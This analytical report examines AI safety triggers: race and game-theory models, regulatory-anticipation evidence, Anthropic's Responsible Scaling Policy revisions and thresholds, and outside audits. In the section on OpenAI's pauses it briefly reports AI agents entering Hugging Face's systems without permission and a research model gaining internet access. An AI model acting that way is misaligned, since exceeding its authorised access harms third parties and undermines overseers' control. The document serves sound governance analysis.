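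The size of d depends on who counts as a rival. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own computers. It measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model for download on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model came out.

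Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may better reflect real ability.

These gaps limit what the developers of closed models could gain by all pausing together. A single company's nearest rival is likely to be another closed developer. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same score, 53, to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, but a lead that small could amount to only weeks. These scores are all for released models,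 so a company's private lead may be longer or shorter than they suggest.

When several developers pause together, d becomes the gap between the leading developer in the group and the leading developer outside it. This is the main appeal of triggers that bind rivals together. A leader that has promised to pause alone can foresee that pausing would achieve little, and Anthropic has dropped such a promise.

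### Hurrying to get ahead of a rule

When a trigger is announced in advance, the people it will restrict can act before it takes effect. Some of the clearest evidence comes from American forests. Under the Endangered Species Act of 1973, a landowner may not damage habitat where a protected species lives, but may fell the same trees before the species moves in. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests mainly in pines over 70 years old and may travel up to 15 miles to find new habitat. Guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income an owner would lose by protecting 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

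An owner can avoid that loss by cutting the pines before they grow old. Suppose there is a 20% chance that woodpeckers will come, and that the rule would then cost the owner $100,000. The expected cost of waiting is $20,000, so the owner is better off cutting early if selling younger timber loses less than that.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, looked for this behaviour in records of more than 1,000 North Carolina forest plots from 1984 to 1990. All the plots were potentially suitable for woodpeckers, and the researchers used each plot's distance from existing colonies to measure how likely the rule was to apply. Owners closer to woodpeckers were more likely to fell their trees, and to fell them younger. Zhang (2004), in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpeckers were more likely to cut,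 and that they tended to clear the whole stand. Neither study could assign woodpeckers to plots at random, so these owners may have differed from others in some other way.

In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, Michael (1998) found that industrial landowners responded to the risk of regulation but other private landowners did not. Frontier developers are more like the industrial landowners, since they plan years ahead and employ people to track legislation.

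Monitoring alone can start the rush. In 2006 the federal wildlife agency told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes, a small city in North Carolina, that it was mapping woodpecker habitat. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) recounts that residents began cutting down mature pines before the agency had designated anything. The city issued 368 timber-cutting permits, which the blog post *More on ESA-Induced Habitat Loss* attributes largely to fear of regulation. Some residents would have cut trees anyway, but the case suggests that starting to test AI models against a threshold may set off a rush before the government has written the rule.

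Lueck and Michael (2004) later found little sign of early felling in the 1990s. By then the agency had softened the rule. A draft manual in 1992 halved the area of old pine that owners had to protect for each colony, and from 1995 a programme exempted owners from further restrictions if they protected an agreed number of birds. The timing suggests that a cheaper and more predictable rule removes much of the reason to rush, although other things also changed between the two decades. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the land, protecting species reduced logging, as the law intended.

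### The green paradox

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn made a similar argument about climate policy. If the owners of coal, oil and gas expect strict limits later, they have a reason to extract and sell more now. Fuel becomes cheaper, people burn more of it, and the policy raises emissions in the years before it takes effect. Sinn called this the "green paradox". Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf note in *Going Full Circle* that most of the research that followed is stylised theory.

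The same economists had already run what they call the first empirical test of the green paradox, in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf, 2012). They used the US Acid Rain Program, which capped the sulphur dioxide that power plants could emit. The program became law in November 1990, but the cap did not apply until January 1995, and at first it covered only 263 generating units that had escaped earlier federal limits. The economists compared plants that had escaped those limits with plants already subject to them, before and after the announcement. Sinn's argument predicts that, before the cap took effect, coal prices would fall and the unregulated plants would burn more coal. It also predicts that these plants would switch to coal with more sulphur, because the owners of that coal had the most to lose.

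Only the first prediction clearly came true. Prices fell, but the economists found no statistically detectable rise in coal burned across all the plants, although those with more freedom to change their purchases did burn more. The plants did not switch to dirtier coal, and if anything they bought cleaner coal. In states where regulators had to approve each company's plans for meeting the cap, companies started reducing sulphur early.

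This is partly because many power companies had little room to take advantage of lower coal prices. They bought most of their coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, and they had to meet local demand for electricity whatever coal cost. AI developers face a similar constraint because they cannot build new data centres in a few months. But if a deadline made it worthwhile, they could quickly move chips they already own from serving customers to training the next model.

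Exempting what already exists strengthens the incentive to finish early. American emission standards in the 1970s applied to new power plants, so owners kept their old boilers running longer. An AI law that exempted existing models would reward developers for finishing before it took effect. Suppose a licensing law starts in twelve months and a developer had planned to cross the threshold in month 15. If finishing in month 11 costs less than the licence, the law brings arrival forward by four months. The law may still delay later and more dangerous models.

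If governments agree to freeze all frontier training as soon as any model reaches a certain capability level, each developer will want to be as far ahead as possible when the freeze begins, because it will keep its position for as long as the freeze lasts.

The effect should be weaker for AI than for forests and coal mines, because trees and coal already exist and their owners can sell them sooner, while a developer has to create a new capability. If the developer is already working as fast as its chips and staff allow, expecting a rule cannot speed it up much. A rush is more likely to come from a developer with resources it can redirect, such as a company that has been using a large share of its computation to serve customers or run safety tests.

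### What a fired trigger tells rivals

When a developer announces that a model has crossed a threshold, rivals learn that the capability is possible and that a competitor has it. If the trigger comes before the threshold is crossed, as a good trigger should, they learn that a competitor is close. Game theorists have studied how competitors respond to such information.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 to 1, and the team with the highest score, its capability minus s, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", so at e = 1 a rival's success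 is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams choose the same level of precautions, s. Cutting precautions by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(e × n), capped at 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when enmity is greater.

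If everyone knows every team's capability, what matters is Δ, the leader's margin over the second team. To overtake a leader that takes precautions s, the second team has to cut its own precautions to just under s − Δ, which is then its chance of winning without a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s to the second team, where e is its enmity toward the leader. The two options are equally good at s = Δ/e, and if the leader takes more precautions than that, the second team will overtake it. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a leader with a margin of 0.8 therefore takes precautions of 0.8 and has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. With a margin of 0.2, the chance is 80%.

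The formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When a trigger fires, the teams move towards the last column. In the second and third rows, this makes a disaster more likely. When teams know only their own capability, a strong team feels safe and takes care, so a reckless team wins only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even two strong teams will cut corners if they are close in capability. In the last row, where enmity is lower and differences in capability are small, making capabilities public makes the race safer.

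These results depend on the assumption that the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Under that assumption, a team that finds it is slightly behind can win by giving up slightly more safety. The model also doesn't represent time, so it shows teams dropping precautions that would have slowed them down, but not how much earlier the technology arrives.

### Adding luck to the race

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxed that assumption. In its model of two states, the chance that state 1 wins is e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)), where k₁ and k₂ are the two states' scores. Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is "decisiveness". At m = 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so the race is close to a coin toss. At m = 50, the same lead gives 99%.

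In the model, publicity has two opposite effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close cut corners on safety. In the main numerical example, the second effect is stronger only when m, which sets how much a lead improves the chance of winning, is above 6. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Below that threshold, publishing capabilities makes a disaster less likely. The race is never more dangerous when states don't know their own capabilities than when they do.

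A fired trigger may itself raise decisiveness, at least as people perceive it. The atomic bomb illustrates this. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. Secrecy tightened, and by 1944 the project had cost 0.4% of the country's GDP. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more dangerous as people grew more confident that effort would succeed. An announcement that an AI model has crossed a threshold could likewise give more confidence to a developer who had doubted that the method would work.

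Their other historical cases fit the model more loosely. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States learned that its rival was slightly ahead, gave its own delayed project priority and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had six by 1990 without setting off a race, but its neighbours might not have raced even if they had known. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, so they don't test the theory.

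In another version of the race, the loser can also cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, since every frontier developer trains and runs its own models. Each side's own caution then protects it less, because the other side may be reckless anyway. In the case where nobody knows any capability, the level of precautions can fall by half if the two sides affect safety equally and enmity is at its maximum.

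### Laggards who gamble

The models so far suggest that the danger is greatest when rivals are nearly tied. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, adds time and reaches a different answer. In its model, two states gradually learn more about a technology, and each can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying early is riskier than deploying after mastering the technology, but it gives a state some chance of winning before its rival does.

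In a simplified model of the laggard's choice, a disaster counts as a loss of 1, a rival's victory as a loss of e, and winning as no loss. Suppose the laggard is certain to lose the race if it waits. If it deploys its crude version at once, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability q, and otherwise loses the race. Deploying has the lower expected loss when e is greater than q/(w + q). With a 10% chance of disaster and a 20% chance of winning, the laggard deploys if e is above one-third. If its chance of winning is only 5%, it deploys only if e is above two-thirds.

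A very weak laggard therefore gives up, while a fairly strong and hostile one takes the gamble. If the hostile laggard caught up with the leader, it would have less reason to gamble because it could achieve the same result with a safer version, so the shared risk would fall. With moderate enmity, catching up raises the risk instead, because the laggard waits while it is behind and deploys only when it draws level.

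A laggard that thinks it has years to catch up can wait. If the leader's trigger fires, the laggard may conclude that it must take risks now or lose. That could happen even when the trigger reveals a moderate lead, which would be fairly safe in the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Another result of the model is risk compensation. Suppose deploying the most powerful version carries a 30% risk of disaster, and both sides hold back. If researchers cut the risk to 15% and both sides then want to deploy it, the total risk rises from zero. Publishing the safeguards that a trigger requires could raise the risk in the same way, by leading rivals who had been holding back to deploy. If the rivals were going to deploy anyway, better safeguards make everyone safer.

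### States that sabotage each other

A state that falls behind can also try to hold its rival back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. Suppose each state gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and its victim gets 0. Sabotage always gives a state one point more than cooperation, so both choose it and end up with 1 instead of 3.

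Root adds the prospect of a "wonder weapon", then repeated rounds, then pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. The effect of repetition is surprising, because fear of later retaliation helps players cooperate in many such games. Perhaps a state that expects a decisive weapon has less to fear from later rounds. A fired trigger would be most dangerous under these assumptions, since a rival would learn from it that the weapon may be near and that little time remains to strike.

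Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes risks that both sides share, such as misuse or loss of control of AI. In the example above, suppose each act of sabotage takes a further 2 points from both states by making such a disaster more likely. Sabotaging a cooperative rival now brings 4 − 2 = 2 points, compared with 3 for not sabotaging. Sabotaging a hostile rival brings −3, compared with −2 for not sabotaging. If the shared loss is only half a point, both states still choose sabotage. Their choice therefore depends on how large each government believes the shared danger to be.

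Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage by rivals to discourage any state from making an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI. They compare this scheme to nuclear deterrence. Under it, a trigger could show rivals that a state is stopping short of such a bid, but it could also give them a reason to attack if they doubt that the state will stop.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

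Even people who want the same outcome can fail to hold back if they don't know how much restraint is enough. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in laboratory games about climate change, in which players contribute to a common effort and all lose if the total falls short of the threshold needed to avert catastrophe. Players cooperated less when they were unsure where the threshold was. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* cites experiments of this kind as a warning for AI, because developers disagree about where unacceptable danger begins.

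A hypothetical game shows why uncertainty about the threshold is so harmful. Ten players must contribute a total of 100 units to prevent a catastrophe in which each would lose 20. If each gives 10, nobody benefits from giving less, because a player who gives 9 saves one unit but loses 20. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150 with equal probability. Withholding one unit raises the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, so the player saves 1 and loses 0.2 on average. Every player does better by giving less, even though each unit withheld adds 2 to the group's expected losses from catastrophe.

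The sharp edge makes players careful in the first version. A published AI trigger does not create one by itself, because people chose where to put it and the real danger may begin below or above that point. A developer that believes this gains little by stopping exactly there. The trigger has a sharp edge only if crossing it has a definite consequence, such as the loss of a licence or the end of other developers' restraint.

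### When a trigger calms a race

A trigger is most likely to calm rivals when it reveals a gap too large for them to close. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons, but they could see how far behind the nuclear powers they were and accepted peaceful technology instead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a similar bargain, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. The bargain needs no outside enforcer, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether it works depends on the size of the gap. The leading AI companies have close scores, so a laggard among them would be hard to persuade to give up.

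Publicity can also help closely matched rivals if luck plays a large part in the race or if they don't much mind losing. Sarah Kreps goes further in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that faster AI development could make relations between states more stable by bringing clarity. The race models only partly support this, because clarity about a narrow gap makes a decisive race more dangerous.

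A trigger's effect also depends on what rivals expect to happen after it fires. If they know only that a developer has crossed a line, they may assume that it will use its advantage. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* therefore recommends that developers and governments disclose in advance what they would do when a trigger fires, and how they would decide. A rival that expects a pause has less reason to take desperate risks, but it also learns when it could overtake the developer.

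Rivals can also learn from a trigger that has not fired, if they trust the tests. Many races begin because one side overestimates the other. Albert Einstein, who had urged the United States to study the atomic bomb, later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail to build one. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning them out "like sausages". By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 such missiles to their own 40. The United States kept building anyway and had more than 1,000 by 1965, so reassurance may need to come before a race has budgets and supporters.

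## What happens when the planner also builds the hazard?

When Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind, it was planning for a hazard of its own making. The company chose the threshold, ran the tests and sold the models. The Environment Agency plans for sea-level rise, but it neither causes the rise nor earns money from it. Anthropic's chief executive accepts this difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the people who build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster.

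### How a developer differs from a flood authority

A developer can stop the hazard it makes, whereas the Environment Agency cannot stop the sea rising and so has to start work on new defences decades early. In the earlier example of a capability index, the lead time put the trigger 20 points below the danger level of 100. A developer that will reliably halt at 100 until the safeguards are ready does not need that margin for its own models, but one that might continue without them does. Either developer also needs a margin for rivals' models, which it cannot stop.

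Developers run their strongest models internally before releasing them, so they see the hazard first, but even they may notice a change late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the version of 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. A week later, it added that this had already occurred.

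The measurements are also less dependable than a tide gauge, because an AI model scores lower when testers put less effort into drawing out its abilities. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy in 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But a company that benefits from a low score has less reason to look for such mistakes, even when they are unintentional.

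Anthropic would benefit a great deal from AI that improves AI, and one of its safety thresholds measures progress towards that goal. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), achieving it is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. The company had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computation, much of which it would presumably have to pay for during a pause.

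The Environment Agency sets its own thresholds too, and it could save money by moving them. But its tide records are public, so anyone can check a new threshold against them. Outsiders can't check an AI company's thresholds this way, because the company holds most of the records of its research.

### From a promise to pause to a promise to report

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to put the matching safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

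A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions if a global catastrophe was imminent, for example because a rogue state was developing AI recklessly, and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. An ordinary competitor with weak safeguards would not have justified the exception. Anthropic would have to consult governments first and make its case publicly as far as possible.

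Version 2.0, from October 2024, contained a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Such a situation could easily arise in a commercial race.

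The 2024 revision also shows how a developer that writes its own rules can respond to a lapse by changing them. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. It had also failed to show that its tests in one area left the required safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, so it replaced that requirement with a more general one. Both changes may have been sensible, but a flood authority that missed an inspection would normally need another body's agreement to inspect half as often.

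On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations unilaterally. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

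In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with some successes. To comply with it, the company's staff had built better filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and developers have stronger models by the time such studies finish.

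Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but US policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need were more than one company could achieve alone. RAND has described its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

The policy itself adds that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace of AI development. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up the promise because of a forecast about its rivals. The 2024 exception would have required Anthropic to identify a particular rival that had reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

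### Promises that wait for rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Zinner was still quoting its wording in November. An appendix contains commitments that bind Anthropic only if its competitors meet a stated condition. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the company's threshold for automated AI research.

If Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors have such models or soon will, Anthropic promises to match their safety measures and to delay development until it does, but only if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a good case for safety.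 It also promises to make a significant effort to adopt any competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but doesn't promise to delay development in the meantime.

If instead one close competitor has weak safeguards, or nobody can tell whether it does, none of the commitments requires a delay, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The public most needs somebody to slow down in this situation, but a lone pause would also achieve least, because it can delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities only by the length of the developer's lead.

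OpenAI and Google DeepMind have competitor clauses as well. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is looser. It recommends certain measures for the whole industry and says that the company's adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols.

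| Policy | Starting position | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | An emergency such as a rogue state close to causing a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pause if safeguards are not ready | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Follow the framework | Other developers not adopting similar protocols |
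| OpenAI, April 2025 | Keep the safeguards | A rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No required delay | Clear evidence of a lead, or strong evidence that all close rivals are careful |

The clauses in the last row set opposite burdens of proof. A company that cannot find out what its rivals are doing must keep its safeguards under OpenAI's clause, but is free to continue under Anthropic's. Developers usually know little about one another's unreleased models. Anthropic's conduct also affects whether its conditions hold. If its rapid progress leads a rival to cut corners to keep up, there will no longer be strong evidence that all its competitors are careful, and everyone could then continue without breaking a promise.

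### The threshold for automated research

The threshold that these commitments depend on has changed repeatedly. The 2023 policy set a threshold for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint that prompted more testing but no longer led automatically to stricter safeguards. It also added a threshold for models that significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it divided the new threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatically speeding up AI development.

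By February 2026 the lower level had become hard to apply. Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that level with a test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

That could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In April Anthropic specified the pace of progress. The policy's example assumes that computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace would make effective compute grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If AI researchers doubled only the logarithmic rate of algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow 27-fold (3 × 9). That is one and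 a half times the original pace, so it would not count as a doubling.

In July Anthropic ruled out another reading of the threshold. Suppose capability used to rise by 10 points a year and would now rise by only 5 without AI assistance, but AI assistance keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what would otherwise have happened, but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold has not been crossed under the July definition. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might stay steady. The definition also requires that AI has plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to greater acceleration.

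That reasoning is coherent, and each revision addressed a real ambiguity. But the April and July changes both ruled out a reading under which the company would have crossed the threshold sooner. In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that developers would change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless. He also expected them to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it had not technically crossed a threshold.

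The July change came a week before the date covered by the August 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic said that leading indicators pointed to a less than twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a 1.97-fold acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

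On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress rather than on its existing models. The statements are compatible because the policy lets the company act on acceleration it expects as well as acceleration it observes. This is a good feature in a plan for a fast-moving hazard, and it weakens the suspicion that Anthropic would always redefine the threshold to avoid crossing it.

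But crossing the threshold has limited consequences. Anthropic plans to keep full records of its AI development and have AI search them for threats, run ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It also has to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model, though even this duty is debatable because it applies once a particular model crosses the threshold, and Anthropic's determination was about the pace of its research.

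A delay would be required only if one of the two competitor conditions held. The leading companies' released models had similar scores in late 2026, so it would be hard to find clear evidence that no competitor would follow soon. Reaching this threshold at Anthropic therefore mainly leads to more monitoring and reporting, whereas reaching a trigger on the Thames means construction has to start.

### Did the promise to pause distort the tests?

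Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who defended version 3.0 of the policy in a personal capacity, argued that demanding requirements had given staff the wrong incentives when they judged whether a model had crossed a threshold. If deciding that it had could halt the company, staff have a strong reason to conclude that the evidence falls short. He also noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the company had warned it might give up key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

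Suppose a company would lose 100 if it ran a dangerous model without safeguards, and a pause that removes the danger would cost it 80. Pausing is worthwhile for the company only if it thinks the model is more than 80% likely to be dangerous. If the company could instead use monitoring that costs 2 and prevents 40% of the harm, monitoring would be worthwhile for any model it thinks is more than 5% likely to be dangerous.

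If the models' chances of being dangerous are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, those above 80% account for 36% of the expected harm, so a pausing policy that the company follows only for those models prevents 36%. A monitoring policy prevents almost 40%, because the company applies it to nearly every model. In this case Karnofsky is right that a weaker requirement can do more good. But if monitoring prevented only 30% of the harm, the pausing policy would be better, even though the company rarely followed it.

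The company's threshold is as high as 80% partly because the company counts only its own losses. If the rest of society would lose another 900, an outside judge who counted the full 1,000 would order a pause whenever the chance of danger exceeded 8%. That would prevent more than 99% of the expected harm. Karnofsky's argument is therefore also a reason to let someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, provided they have enough information to judge.

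GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, gave the policy a mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep. It valued the transparency of the Risk Reports and the roadmap, but noted that both still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic would find it hard to dismiss this concern, because it takes credit for the spread of similar policies after 2023.

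Critics made a more basic objection to the claim that a pause would hand the lead to less careful developers. They argued that a company remains cautious only if it acts cautiously, whatever it intends. If it continues past the point where it said it would have to stop, it is behaving like the rivals it warned about. Its lead makes the world safer only if it uses that lead differently than they would, for example by spending more on safeguards or delaying a dangerous release. Outsiders can check some of this, but only if the company says in advance what it will do.

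They also objected to treating a lack of political will as an outside condition. Politicians decide how seriously to take a danger partly by watching the people who know most about it, and a company that warns of catastrophe while speeding up development gives them a reason to doubt the warning. In robust decision making terms, Anthropic had put political will in X, the factors outside its control, even though its own actions affected it. The critics are right about the direction of the influence, but nobody has measured its strength. Anthropic does campaign for regulation. A long, costly pause might have persuaded legislators, or it might only have shifted their attention to the company's rivals.

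Anthropic has kept to its position. According to Tom's Hardware, it said in June 2026 that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change which company led. Criticism grew after Anthropic's November filing. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a public statement against pursuing AI that can build itself.

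The filing fits Karnofsky's prediction and the critics' view equally well, so it does not settle the argument. As Karnofsky predicted, Anthropic acknowledged crossing a threshold once doing so no longer meant a pause. But an admission with few consequences for the company does not show how it would act if the consequences were serious.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. On 18 August, a few weeks after its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules. From 20 September to 1 October, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

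In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI reported that it now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's output through a central system within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also now requires models to pass one review before staff can use them and another before release. The company had paused its most advanced work for eleven days to deal with a safety problem, which shows that a leading developer can stop alone despite competition.

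But eleven days is only about a tenth of the 3.6 months that METR found AI time horizons take to double. A rival several months behind could not have caught up, and investors had little time to move their money. OpenAI did not have to choose between safety and its position in the industry, but a six-month pause might force it to.

The September problem was also unusually clear. Engineers can establish whether a model reached the internet, whereas they might argue for months over whether AI has doubled the pace of research. OpenAI knew roughly how to fix the problem and decided for itself when to resume. A pause at a capability threshold might have to last until researchers solve a problem they do not yet understand, with no obvious date for restarting. Nobody has yet seen how OpenAI or its rivals would behave in that situation.

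Developers could still learn from the two pauses how to write triggers. A rule that stops training after any unauthorised internet access is much harder to reinterpret than one about the overall pace of AI research. The internet-access rule would miss a dangerous model that stayed inside its test environment, so it could supplement but not replace a capability threshold.

### How much can outside checks help?

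Pollution audits provide unusually good evidence on outside review. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

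Anthropic's rules include some of these protections. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company, and should not depend entirely on such companies for its income. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to represent the public interest in Anthropic's governance, must approve the reviewer. But Anthropic chooses the reviewer, and Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

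METR (2026) nevertheless publicly criticised Anthropic in May, finding that the automated-research section of the company's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought showed little about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. METR also noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see.

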